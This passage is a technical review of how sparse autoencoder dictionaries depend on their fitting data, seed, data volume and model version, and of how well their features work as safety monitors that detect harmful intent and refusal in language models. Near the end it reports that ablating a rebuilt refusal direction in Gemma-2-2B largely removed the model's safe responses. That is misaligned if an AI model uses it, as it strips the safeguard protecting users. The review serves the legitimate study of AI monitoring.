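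Li and colleagues then kept the chat text but changed how they fed it to the model. When conversations are joined into blocks, the tokens of one conversation can draw on an unrelated one before it, which alters their activations. Processing each conversation separately raised the share of clear features on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 10.2 to 21.1 percent, a larger gain than switching from web text to chat. Longer inputs do not seem to be the reason. In a check on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with both methods limited to 2,048 tokens, separate processing still reduced the distortion of the model's output distribution, measured by KL divergence, to about a third. Dictionaries fitted on the same documents can therefore differ a good deal depending on whether the documents are processed separately or in blocks.

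## Adding target-domain text to a dictionary and using its features as detectors

A much simpler alternative to a detector built on a sparse dictionary is a linear probe fitted directly to the model's activations. The dictionary computes its features from those same activations, so they add no information. They can still make a better detector if they narrow the probe's choice of directions. A probe on raw activations can use any direction, including one that mixes the concept with quirks of the labelled examples, whereas a probe on a few features can use only directions that helped reconstruct a large body of text. If those directions match real concepts, the restriction should help when labels are scarce or the test data differs from the training data.

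This works only if the dictionary contains suitable features. The refusal experiment on Qwen suggests that adding text about the subject to the fitting corpus is one way to get them.

### Oversampling one topic

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic looked for features specific to biological weapons in their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had 34 million features. They found few, and the most relevant ones covered dangerous or illegal items in general. The researchers then oversampled the subject by adding synthetic text about it to the fitting corpus. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the features most useful for predicting harmful prompts were then much narrower and specific to the topic. The evidence consists of a few example features, so it does not show how reliably the method works.

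The frequency argument from the Qwen experiment explains why a little topical text can have a large effect. If a share $s$ of the corpus is topical, a concept's overall frequency is

$$p = (1-s)\,p_{\text{general}} + s\,p_{\text{topic}}$$

Suppose a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens of general text and once in 1,000 tokens of topical text. If 1 percent of the fitting data is topical, the concept's overall frequency rises a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000. By the rule of thumb from the Claude dictionaries, a dictionary would then need about 100,000 live features to include one for the concept, instead of 10 million. Concepts that occur only in the general text become 1 percent rarer with this mix, but with 90 percent topical text they become ten times rarer, and many could lose their features.

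Anthropic similarly suggests that finding every feature in a layer might take more computation than developers can currently devote to training a model, so steering the dictionary towards safety topics may be the only practical option.

### Classifiers on oversampled features

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether such features improve detection. They trained two logistic regression classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biology, one on feature strengths and the other on raw activations from the same middle layer. They did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose dictionary had 1 million features. The labelled training prompts were all synthetic, while the test data consisted of several synthetic sets and one called "human".

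A classifier needs a single list of feature strengths for the whole prompt. It can use the strengths at the last token, or it can use max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt.

With max-pooling, the feature classifiers matched or slightly beat the raw-activation classifiers on the synthetic test sets. On the human set, max-pooling did worse than using the last token, and for Sonnet the raw activations slightly outperformed the features. Oversampling improved the feature classifier on every test set except the human one.

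That exception is important for a monitor because people write much of the text it processes. The added dictionary text and the labelled prompts were both synthetic, so the new features may partly reflect the style of generated text. Bricken and colleagues suggest that max-pooling may be another cause, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt and therefore more ways to overfit the synthetic examples.

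Features had their clearest advantage on a synthetic test set translated into other languages and encodings. With a dictionary fitted on a mix that was 90 percent biology text, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw classifier. This is encouraging because a monitor will be used on languages missing from its labelled data. But the dictionary was also fitted on a lot of unlabelled biology text, while the raw classifier was trained only on the labelled prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using features.

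If a model's training text marks the human and assistant turns, the text used to fit the dictionary and the classifier has to mark them too. Adding the missing markers to the classifier's data improved its performance.

Inspecting the features did reveal a flaw in the labelled data. One of the features that counted most strongly towards "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting. It was active on 10 to 15 percent of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. The researchers appended text of this kind to 300 harmful prompts, making three versions of each. Both classifiers, including the one that used features, rated almost all of the 900 results as harmless.

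Bricken and colleagues also fitted a classifier to the reconstruction error alone, the part of the activations that the dictionary leaves out. It performed about as well as the classifiers fitted to features or raw activations. The error evidently still carries much of the relevant information, perhaps because the sparsity penalty makes features activate too weakly, which leaves part of each feature in the error. They present all of these results as preliminary and suggest using raw activations where classification performance matters most.

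### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who ran the chat-data experiments on Gemma 2 9B IT, set out to test features on unfamiliar data. They chose to detect harmful intent, meaning whether a user is asking for something harmful, regardless of whether the model refuses. They expected a probe on a few features to ignore accidental patterns in the training set and therefore transfer better than a raw probe.

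The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to comply) to some of the harmful requests and placed some harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The unfamiliar test set used different sources, two jailbreaks absent from training and two new harmless tasks. The data included 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 unfamiliar test examples.

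A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single dictionary feature could fit even the training data. Combinations of five or more features closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set and do well on similar data. But these combinations did clearly worse than the raw probe on the unfamiliar prompts, contrary to the team's prediction.

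Those results already include the benefit of fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data. The team also added the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning mix, repeating them different numbers of times. This is close to a direct test of oversampling, and it made no difference they could distinguish from noise. Resetting some of the dictionary's features before fine-tuning, to make room for new ones, did not clearly help detection either. A few thousand prompts may be too little text to create new features, or the chat data may already have included enough harmful requests.

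The experiment could hardly have shown dictionary features outperforming the raw probe, which left almost no room for improvement. Inspecting the features also helped the team improve the data used to train the raw probe. One of the features that best separated the two training sources responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions while the harmful requests were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which probably made the raw probe more robust.

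Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, objected to a broader reading of the result. He argued that even a dictionary that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe can use. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the dictionaries did not find the right concepts. On either view, the result is still evidence about how well the features work as detectors, but it is weaker evidence about whether they are useful for exploring a model.

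Artificial data can show whether SAEs fall short even when the activations contain the right concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from features that the researchers specify, so they know which features are present in each one. In the paper's tests, linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent features had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. F1 combines the share of positives that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The probes had the advantage of labels, but concepts missing from the activations cannot explain the gap.

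### Where features have done better

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 labelled datasets. It also tested four conditions in which features might be expected to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test data. Features did better in some cases but had no consistent advantage over simple baselines. Smith and colleagues highlight another of the paper's findings that bears on the Anthropic results. Max-pooled features can beat a raw probe applied to a single token, but they do not systematically beat one that learns which tokens to attend to. Some of the apparent benefit of features may therefore come from using the whole prompt.

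Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes SAE probes that detect personal information for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. When fitted on synthetic data, these probes generalised to real data much better than other probes did, whereas max-pooled features did poorly at this kind of transfer in the Anthropic experiment. The type of concept may explain the difference, since names and addresses are easier to recognise from the wording than harmful intent is. These results come from the companies that built and used the system, so an outside comparison would be valuable.

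Features also seem to help when there are no harmful examples to learn from. An ordinary probe can't be trained in this setting because it needs examples of both classes. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) instead fits detectors to safe data alone and looks for inputs that deviate from it. Applying an existing anomaly detector to SAE features raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. The choice of safe text matters a great deal with this method, because the detector can flag anything unusual relative to that text.

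### Fine-tuning, boosting and single-domain dictionaries

There are several ways to adapt a general dictionary to a new domain. The simplest is to continue fitting all its weights on domain text, but the dictionary may then lose features that are useful in other domains. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov et al., 2025) proposes SAE Boost, which leaves the old dictionary unchanged and trains a small second SAE on the old dictionary's errors.

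For each activation $h$ from the domain text, the old dictionary produces a reconstruction $\hat h$. The second SAE also receives $h$, but its target is the remaining error:

$$e = h-\hat h, \qquad \hat e = W'_D\,z', \qquad \min\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim D_{\text{domain}}}\big[\|e-\hat e\|_2^2\big]$$

Here $z'$ lists the strengths of the new features, and $W'_D$ contains their directions. Allowing an average of five active features per token keeps $z'$ sparse. In use, the combined reconstruction is $\hat h+\hat e$. The second decoder has no constant offset, so it adds nothing when none of its features are active. The result is a wider dictionary in which the old entries are frozen.

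Koriagin and colleagues tested the method on Qwen 2.5 7B with chemistry, Russian text and United Nations (UN) debates. They added 1,024 features for each domain and trained on 1 billion tokens. Explained variance rose from 57.1 to 71.6 percent on chemistry and from 45.5 to 72.5 percent on Russian. The next table compares the method with alternatives on the UN debates. "Extended" means adding 1,024 randomly initialised features to the old dictionary and training only those. "Stitched" means fine-tuning a copy of the dictionary and transferring the 1,024 features that changed most.

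| Method | General text: explained variance | General text: L0 | UN debates: explained variance | UN debates: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.9% | 50 | 69.3% | 56 |
| SAE Boost | 71.9% | 50 | 77.4% | 61 |
| Extended | 71.6% | 52 | 77.4% | 64 |
| Stitched | 71.9% | 50 | 70.3% | 57 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.5% | 81 | 85.0% | 50 |

Full fine-tuning reconstructs the debates far better than the other methods and uses the fewest active features, but it badly damages performance on general text. It could suit a tool that reads only one kind of material. For mixed input, boosting is safer, and it is slightly more efficient than extending the dictionary. Koriagin and colleagues also found that boosting offered a better trade-off than fine-tuning on mixtures of general and domain text.

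Boosting needs a lot of domain text, though. With fewer than 100 million tokens, the second SAE reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31 percent. The harm became negligible only after about 200 million tokens. Labelled safety datasets are usually much smaller, so a developer would probably need to collect unlabelled conversations or generate text, which risks fitting features to a synthetic style.

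Boosting may also miss concepts that the old dictionary can represent only by combining several features. Suppose the old dictionary has no single feature for a concept but recovers a fraction $f$ of its direction by combining others. The remaining squared error is $(1-f)^2$ of what it would be with no recovery. At $f=0.8$ that is 4 percent, so giving the concept its own feature in the second SAE would reduce the error very little. The Qwen web dictionary could similarly approximate refusal only by combining dozens of features. A single clean feature for refusal would help a monitor, but training for reconstruction might not produce one.

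Another approach is to fit a new dictionary on the domain alone. *Resurrecting the Salmon* fitted medical dictionaries to layer 20 activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 clinical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. These dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than the public Gemma Scope dictionaries across a range of sparsity levels. Some of that gain may come from format, since every example had the same layout and most were multiple-choice exam questions.

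The clinical examples also show that a feature can be easy to interpret but of little use. Features from the medical dictionary responded to taste sensations or infectious mononucleosis, while those from Gemma Scope responded to the word "often" or to the articles "a" and "an". Automated descriptions predicted the activity of both kinds well, with F1 scores above 0.9 in the published examples, but only the medical features would be useful to a doctor.

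A dictionary with very high explained variance can still make errors on the tokens a detector relies on. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) fitted dictionaries to synthetic medical notes containing personal information, for models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. All explained more than 98.8 percent of the variance on held-out notes, but in deep layers of the Llama and Qwen models, reconstruction was worse at the tokens that held the personal information.

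Neither the boosting study nor the medical study compares its features with a raw probe on a detection task. This omission is common. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* observes that most research judges SAEs by indirect measures such as reconstruction error. Boosted and single-domain dictionaries may well make better detectors than general ones, but they could still fall short of an ordinary probe, as the fine-tuned Gemma dictionaries did despite improving on their originals.

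### Selecting features on one dataset and testing them on four others

Training an SAE takes no labels, but turning one of its features into a detector does. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) examined how much the outcome depends on the choice of labelled data. They studied answerability, meaning whether a model has the information to answer a question. They used the public Gemma Scope dictionaries for layers 20 and 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, each with 131,000 features.

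They selected features on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. For each feature, they fitted a scale and an offset to predict the label from its value at the last token, then kept the features that predicted best. They fitted raw linear probes to the same examples. Besides held-out SQuAD questions, the tests used four other datasets:

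- IDK has SQuAD-style questions about short passages.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, some paired with a passage that does not answer them.
- Equation has simple arithmetic in which a variable may have no value.
- Celebrity asks about either a famous actor or an invented name.

On SQuAD, the best features at layer 31 had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for the raw probe. Outside SQuAD, neither method was reliable. Several features and the probe did well on Equation, and a few features matched the probe on IDK. On Celebrity, a few features transferred reasonably well, but the probe did poorly. The selected features did badly on BoolQ. Results at layer 20 were generally worse.

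When Heindrich and colleagues repeated the search on each dataset separately, they found single features with more than 80 percent accuracy on every one, so the poor transfer was not due to a lack of suitable features. Layer 20 had good features for BoolQ, Equation and Celebrity, but they were different from the ones selected using SQuAD. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

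The labelled examples therefore act as a second fitting corpus. The main experiments used each feature's value before the activation threshold, which is a linear function of the activation, $w_j\cdot h+b_j$. In effect, every feature is a ready-made linear probe, and the labelled data picks one:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j\ \text{accuracy}\big(w_j\cdot h+b_j;\ D_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

The text used to fit the SAE determines which directions $w_j$ are available, and $D_{\text{labelled}}$ determines which of them the detector uses. The only data that affect a raw probe are $D_{\text{labelled}}$ and the text used to train the model.

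Choosing from a fixed list gives some protection against chance patterns. On 2,000 balanced examples, a feature unrelated to the label would average 50 percent accuracy, and the best of 131,000 independent ones would reach only about 55 percent by chance. An accuracy of 80 percent must therefore reflect a real pattern in the data, but that pattern may be specific to the dataset, as the link between concept and format was in the two-coordinate example.

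Transfer became considerably worse when the researchers selected on BoolQ instead of SQuAD, even though the task and the number of examples were the same. BoolQ's unanswerable questions were all made by pairing a question with the passage of a similar example, so they represent only one way for a question to be unanswerable. The variety of cases mattered, whereas rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference to either method.

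Raw probes fitted to ten random samples of SQuAD had similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. A developer who fitted one probe and tested it only on SQuAD would not have noticed this variation.

A feature's score on labelled data also does little to predict the effect of changing that feature, so a good detector can be a poor means of controlling the model. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, switched off individual features in four pairs of models and dictionaries. Predictions based on how each feature correlated with the output got the direction of the effect right in only 17 to 35 percent of cases, compared with 91 to 97 percent for predictions from the model's gradients.

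The same dependence on labelled data appears in a recent attempt to find safety features on a large scale. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, wanted to choose varied training examples for safety fine-tuning. They used a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B with about 131,000 features and scored each feature by comparing how often it was active on safety prompts and on Alpaca:

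$$\text{score}_j = \log\frac{p_j^{\text{safety}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safety}}} - \log\frac{p_j^{\text{Alpaca}}}{1-p_j^{\text{Alpaca}}}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of prompts that activate feature $j$, and any feature with a positive score counts as safety-related. With the same dictionary and comparison set, 54,390 features qualified using TRIDENT-Edge, a set of harmful prompts, and 30,861 qualified using OR-Bench, whose prompts look harmful but are mostly harmless.

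Most of the 50 highest-scoring features for TRIDENT-Edge concerned topics such as violence or crime, but the researchers judged ten to be generic, including one for beauty treatments and one for music events. Such topics may score highly just because Alpaca rarely mentions them. The feature with the third-lowest score responds to questions and question marks. The DeepMind experiment also took its harmless prompts from Alpaca, and a question-mark feature separated the two classes there for the same reason. A monitor that weighted features by these scores would count a question mark as evidence that a request is harmless.

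## Separating the effect of data from random seed, data volume and model version

Changing the random seed produces a different dictionary even when the fitting text is identical, because fitting starts from random weights and usually takes the data in a random order. Dictionaries fitted on different corpora may also differ in the amount of data or the version of the model used. The main comparison in the Qwen experiment on refusal controlled for the number of tokens and the model, but not for the seed.

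### Matching features between two dictionaries

The features of an SAE have no natural order. Shuffling them leaves the SAE's output unchanged, so feature 500 of one dictionary need not correspond to feature 500 of another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore searched for the best one-to-one pairing. They measured how closely two features agree by the cosine similarity of their directions:

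$$S_{ij} = \frac{d_i\cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}, \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i S_{i,\pi(i)}$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction from the first dictionary, $d'_j$ is a direction from the second, and $\pi$ matches each feature of the first to a different feature of the second. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best $\pi$.

The one-to-one rule sometimes matches a feature to something other than its closest counterpart. Suppose feature A has similarity 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, while B has 0.85 with X and 0.1 with Y. Both are closest to X, but the best pairing is A with Y and B with X, because its total similarity is 1.65, compared with 1.0 for A with X and B with Y.

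Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights, which determine when a feature activates. They called a feature "shared" if both runs gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, and an "orphan" otherwise. A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, which is much closer than chance would usually produce, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle.

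Some studies match each feature to its nearest counterpart, even if several features share the same one. This usually makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules, the features matched under both made up 97.8 percent of those matched under either.

Features that point the same way may still activate on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models by removing a feature, separately removing its partner from another seed's dictionary, and comparing the changes in the model's output. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary width, the second change came close to the first for 12 to 70 percent of pairs, including poorly aligned ones. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small language model and looked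 only at features with a close match in every other run. These features mostly activated on the same tokens as their matches, with a median correlation of 0.90.

### How much a new seed changes

Paulo and Belrose first compared two dictionaries of 32,768 features each, trained with different random seeds on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order, but they shared only 42 percent of their features. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

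Many orphans are easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test rated its description highly, yet the feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. If a researcher finds a clear feature on one corpus and not on another, the difference may therefore come from the random seed rather than the data.

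Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with different random seeds overlapped less when they were wider or had more active features, and overlapped more after longer training. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar effect of width in its Gemini dictionaries, where 91.8 percent of features had a match across seeds at a width of 512, but only 54.5 percent did at 32,768.

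TopK dictionaries also depended more on the seed than ReLU ones, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues measured seed dependence in GPT-2 dictionaries with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
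| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU dictionary is much more reproducible but reconstructs activations less well. The refusal test used ReLU dictionaries for Qwen, so a new seed would probably have changed them less than the 30 percent figure from Llama suggests.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs. With suitable design choices, their TopK dictionaries reached an average similarity of 0.80 over matched pairs of features. This average can be high even when many individual features fall below 0.7. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly recommends reporting seed stability alongside reconstruction loss.

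Repeating every fit takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features would recur. They used TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70m, with three seeds for each sparsity setting. After 1 billion tokens, the share of features that recurred in both other runs was 64 percent with 64 active features per token, 56 percent with 128, and 3 percent with 256. At the sparsest setting, a classifier using six simple statistics predicted recurrence with an AUROC of 0.869.

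The best single predictor of whether a feature recurred was how close its direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.816. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Activation frequency gave only 0.610, so a rare feature is not necessarily unreliable. The classifier also worked on GPT-2 small, with an AUROC of 0.772, once the researchers had rescaled the statistics for that model. A developer with a single dictionary could use such a classifier to flag doubtful features, though it would not reveal features the run missed.

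### Subspaces reproduce better than single features

An orphan feature does not always mean that the other dictionary lacks the information. Suppose one dictionary has three features along $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and a second has features along

$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac13(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

Each set has three directions at right angles to each other, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 would yield no matches.

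Gerasimov and colleagues found a comparable pattern in real dictionaries. They fitted 96 TopK SAEs to GPT-2 with the same data in the same order. The features that almost never reappeared across runs occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and their main directions in one run also approximated the unstable features in other runs well. Different seeds seem to divide roughly the same region of activation space in different ways.

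The researchers then built artificial data in which some of the true features lay in a shared two-dimensional subspace. SAEs recovered the other features almost perfectly from every seed, but those in the subspace reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it accounts for all the unstable features in a language model.

Unstable features also contributed little to reconstruction. Masking four times as many unstable features as stable ones did much less damage, and the larger number allowed for their lower activation frequency. A monitor can still perform worse if its concept falls in an unstable region, because one run may give the concept a clean feature and the next may spread it over several.

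Comparing corpora by counting matched features treats every change of direction as a loss, even when the subspace is the same. The refusal test on Qwen was less prone to this problem because it also let each dictionary combine several features to rebuild a known direction.

### Fewer tokens from the same corpus

Data volume is another possible confounder, because specialised corpora are usually smaller than general ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of volume by fitting dictionaries on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activations from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They compared each dictionary with a reference fitted on 500 million activations.

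Reconstruction levelled off with relatively little data. BatchTopK dictionaries limit active features across a batch instead of at each token. On Gemma-2-2B, their loss recovered was on average 0.7 percentage points below the reference with 5 million activations and 0.2 points below with 25 or 50 million. Loss recovered is a lenient measure, but other scores, such as how well a single feature could identify a labelled concept, also showed no consistent benefit from the full number of activations.

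The features themselves converged much more slowly. The next table shows the share of features that matched the 500-million reference under Paulo and Belrose's definition.

| Model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
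| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The dictionaries fitted on little data were still somewhat related to the reference. In the Gemma BatchTopK dictionary fitted on 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67 percent of features, but the similarities were mostly well below 0.7. Partners with such low similarity can have quite different meanings. For example, one feature from a small ReLU dictionary activated on words about cancer and other medical topics, while its partner in the reference activated on mathematical expressions and code.

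These percentages need their own baseline, because two dictionaries fitted on 500 million activations from different seeds would not match completely either. It is also unclear from the paper whether the smaller runs took fewer optimisation steps. If they did, some of the gap comes from shorter training rather than less text.

More data reduces the dependence on the seed but does not remove it. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable share fell as training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, but levelled off at about 8 percent. Ghosh and colleagues give a theoretical reason. They proved that dictionaries fitted on a sample and on the full data converge to the same features as the data grows, but only if the objective has a single best set of features and training finds it. The first condition fails when several sets of directions describe a subspace equally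 well.

A fair comparison of corpora therefore needs equal token counts. Similar reconstruction scores do not guarantee similar features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* fitted its medical dictionaries on about 50 million tokens. They reconstructed medical text well, but a second run might have produced substantially different features.

Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations they kept. Random sampling preserved the mix of the original data. Farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation least like those already chosen, favoured unusual activations with large norms. At 5 million activations, it raised the average norm on Gemma by 29 percent. The resulting dictionaries reconstructed ordinary text less well, but their features had more accurate automated descriptions in 79 percent of comparisons. Filtering a corpus for variety therefore changes the distribution a dictionary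 is trained on, even when every document comes from the same source.

### Text sampled from the model itself

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, proposed that some of the instability comes from fitting corpora that contain material the model never learned to handle. Such material, they argue, may lead the SAE to learn features that reflect the corpus rather than the model. They therefore had each model generate its own corpus. They gave it only the start-of-text token, sampled a continuation, and repeated this until they had about 100 million tokens for most models. They then fitted TopK dictionaries from two seeds on this text and on several external datasets.

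The results on Pythia base models partly support the argument. For Pythia 2.8B, 29.1 percent of features were shared across seeds when the fitting data was text the model had generated, compared with 12.8 to 22.3 percent for three sets of instructions and answers, a format that base models are not trained for. For Pythia 1.4B, self-generated text gave a clearly higher share than only one of the three sets. Both models also had a higher share with their own text than with the other model's text, at 29.1 against 22.9 percent for Pythia 2.8B and 71.5 against 68.9 percent for Pythia 1.4B.

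Ordinary web text did at least as well in nearly every case, however.

| Model | Self-generated | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is already familiar to these models and that their own samples were too uniform. For example, the first tokens of the Gemma samples covered only 0.4 percent of the model's vocabulary. This explanation is plausible, but it adds variety as a second cause of stability, and the instruction datasets may also have been less varied. The experiment cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of variety. Many of the differences are also small for a comparison based on two seeds.

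Self-generated text did better on other measures. Classifiers using dictionaries fitted on it were the most accurate in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task. In five of the seven models, all but the two Pythia models, it also produced fewer "fake features", which the researchers define as features that activate on more than 10 percent of random token sequences. Reconstruction quality varied less across test sets than with FineWeb, but about as much as with the Pile.

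The study did not include chat models. Sampling from the start token is also a poor fit for safety monitors, because a base model will presumably write harmful requests about as rarely as they occur in its training data. A dictionary fitted to those samples would then be unlikely to learn a feature for such requests, even if training with a different seed produced much the same dictionary.

### From base model to chat model

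Developers often update a chat model while keeping its base model, so it matters whether a dictionary still works after the update. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, fitted separate dictionaries to the base and chat versions of three models, all on the Pile. They tested both dictionaries on the chat model's activations for the same kind of text.

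| Chat model | Explained variance, chat SAE | Explained variance, base SAE | Loss recovered, chat SAE | Loss recovered, base SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 69.2% | 60.9% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 76.1% | 59.2% | 95.8% | 97.6% |
| Gemma v1 2B | 79.1% | below zero | 99.4% | 25.3% |

On Mistral and Qwen, the base dictionary preserved the chat model's predictions about as well as the chat dictionary did, although it explained noticeably less variance. It failed completely on Gemma, probably because the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions differ by an unusually large amount. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* likewise concludes that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning.

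These figures exclude activations with extremely large norms, which make up less than 1 percent of the total and occur mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Base dictionaries reconstructed these activations very badly, and including them lowered explained variance on Mistral to 32 percent. Fitting the dictionary further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations raised it to 65 percent, close to the 69 percent reached by a dictionary fitted from scratch on 800 million tokens.

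Switching the text from the Pile to Mistral's own answers to about 50 instructions also lowered the chat dictionary's explained variance, from 69 to 54 percent. On those answers, the base dictionary's explained variance was only 5 percentage points lower than the chat dictionary's. On Qwen, changing the text and changing the model each lowered explained variance by nearly 10 points.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) also separated the effect of data from that of model version, using six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They fitted TopK dictionaries with 65,536 features to base models on 2 billion tokens of general text. Switching the test text to LMSYS conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and switching to the chat model's activations added another 2 to 3. For the Qwen2.5 dictionaries, it rose very little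 at either step, perhaps because the base models had seen many conversations in training.

The usual explanation for transfer is that the activations of the two models are nearly the same. Galichin and colleagues think this is incomplete. They ran both models on identical text and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17 percent of the total. For these they computed two ratios:

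$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|h_{\text{chat}}-\hat h_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|h_{\text{chat}}-h_{\text{base}}\|^2}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}}\cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}}\cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

ER compares the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two activations. It was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionary captured part of what was new in the chat model. In IR, $F$ is the set of active features, and the two models shared only 10 to 50 percent of them. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the features stay relevant but chat training changes when and how strongly they activate. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) also found that fine-tuning a Qwen chat model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of features.

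Similar activations must still explain much of the transfer, since they were nearly parallel for at least 83 percent of tokens. The low overlap in active features is less surprising because the researchers selected tokens where the models disagreed.

Their test on refusal is more direct. In Gemma-2-2B, they ranked the base dictionary's features by how much more they activated on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once in the chat model and once in the base model. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 features. Removing the direction rebuilt from the chat model's top 64 cut the share of safe responses from 100 percent to about 10 percent, while removing the one rebuilt from the base model's top 64 cut it only to about 70 percent. The prompt format differed between the two models, which may explain some of the difference.

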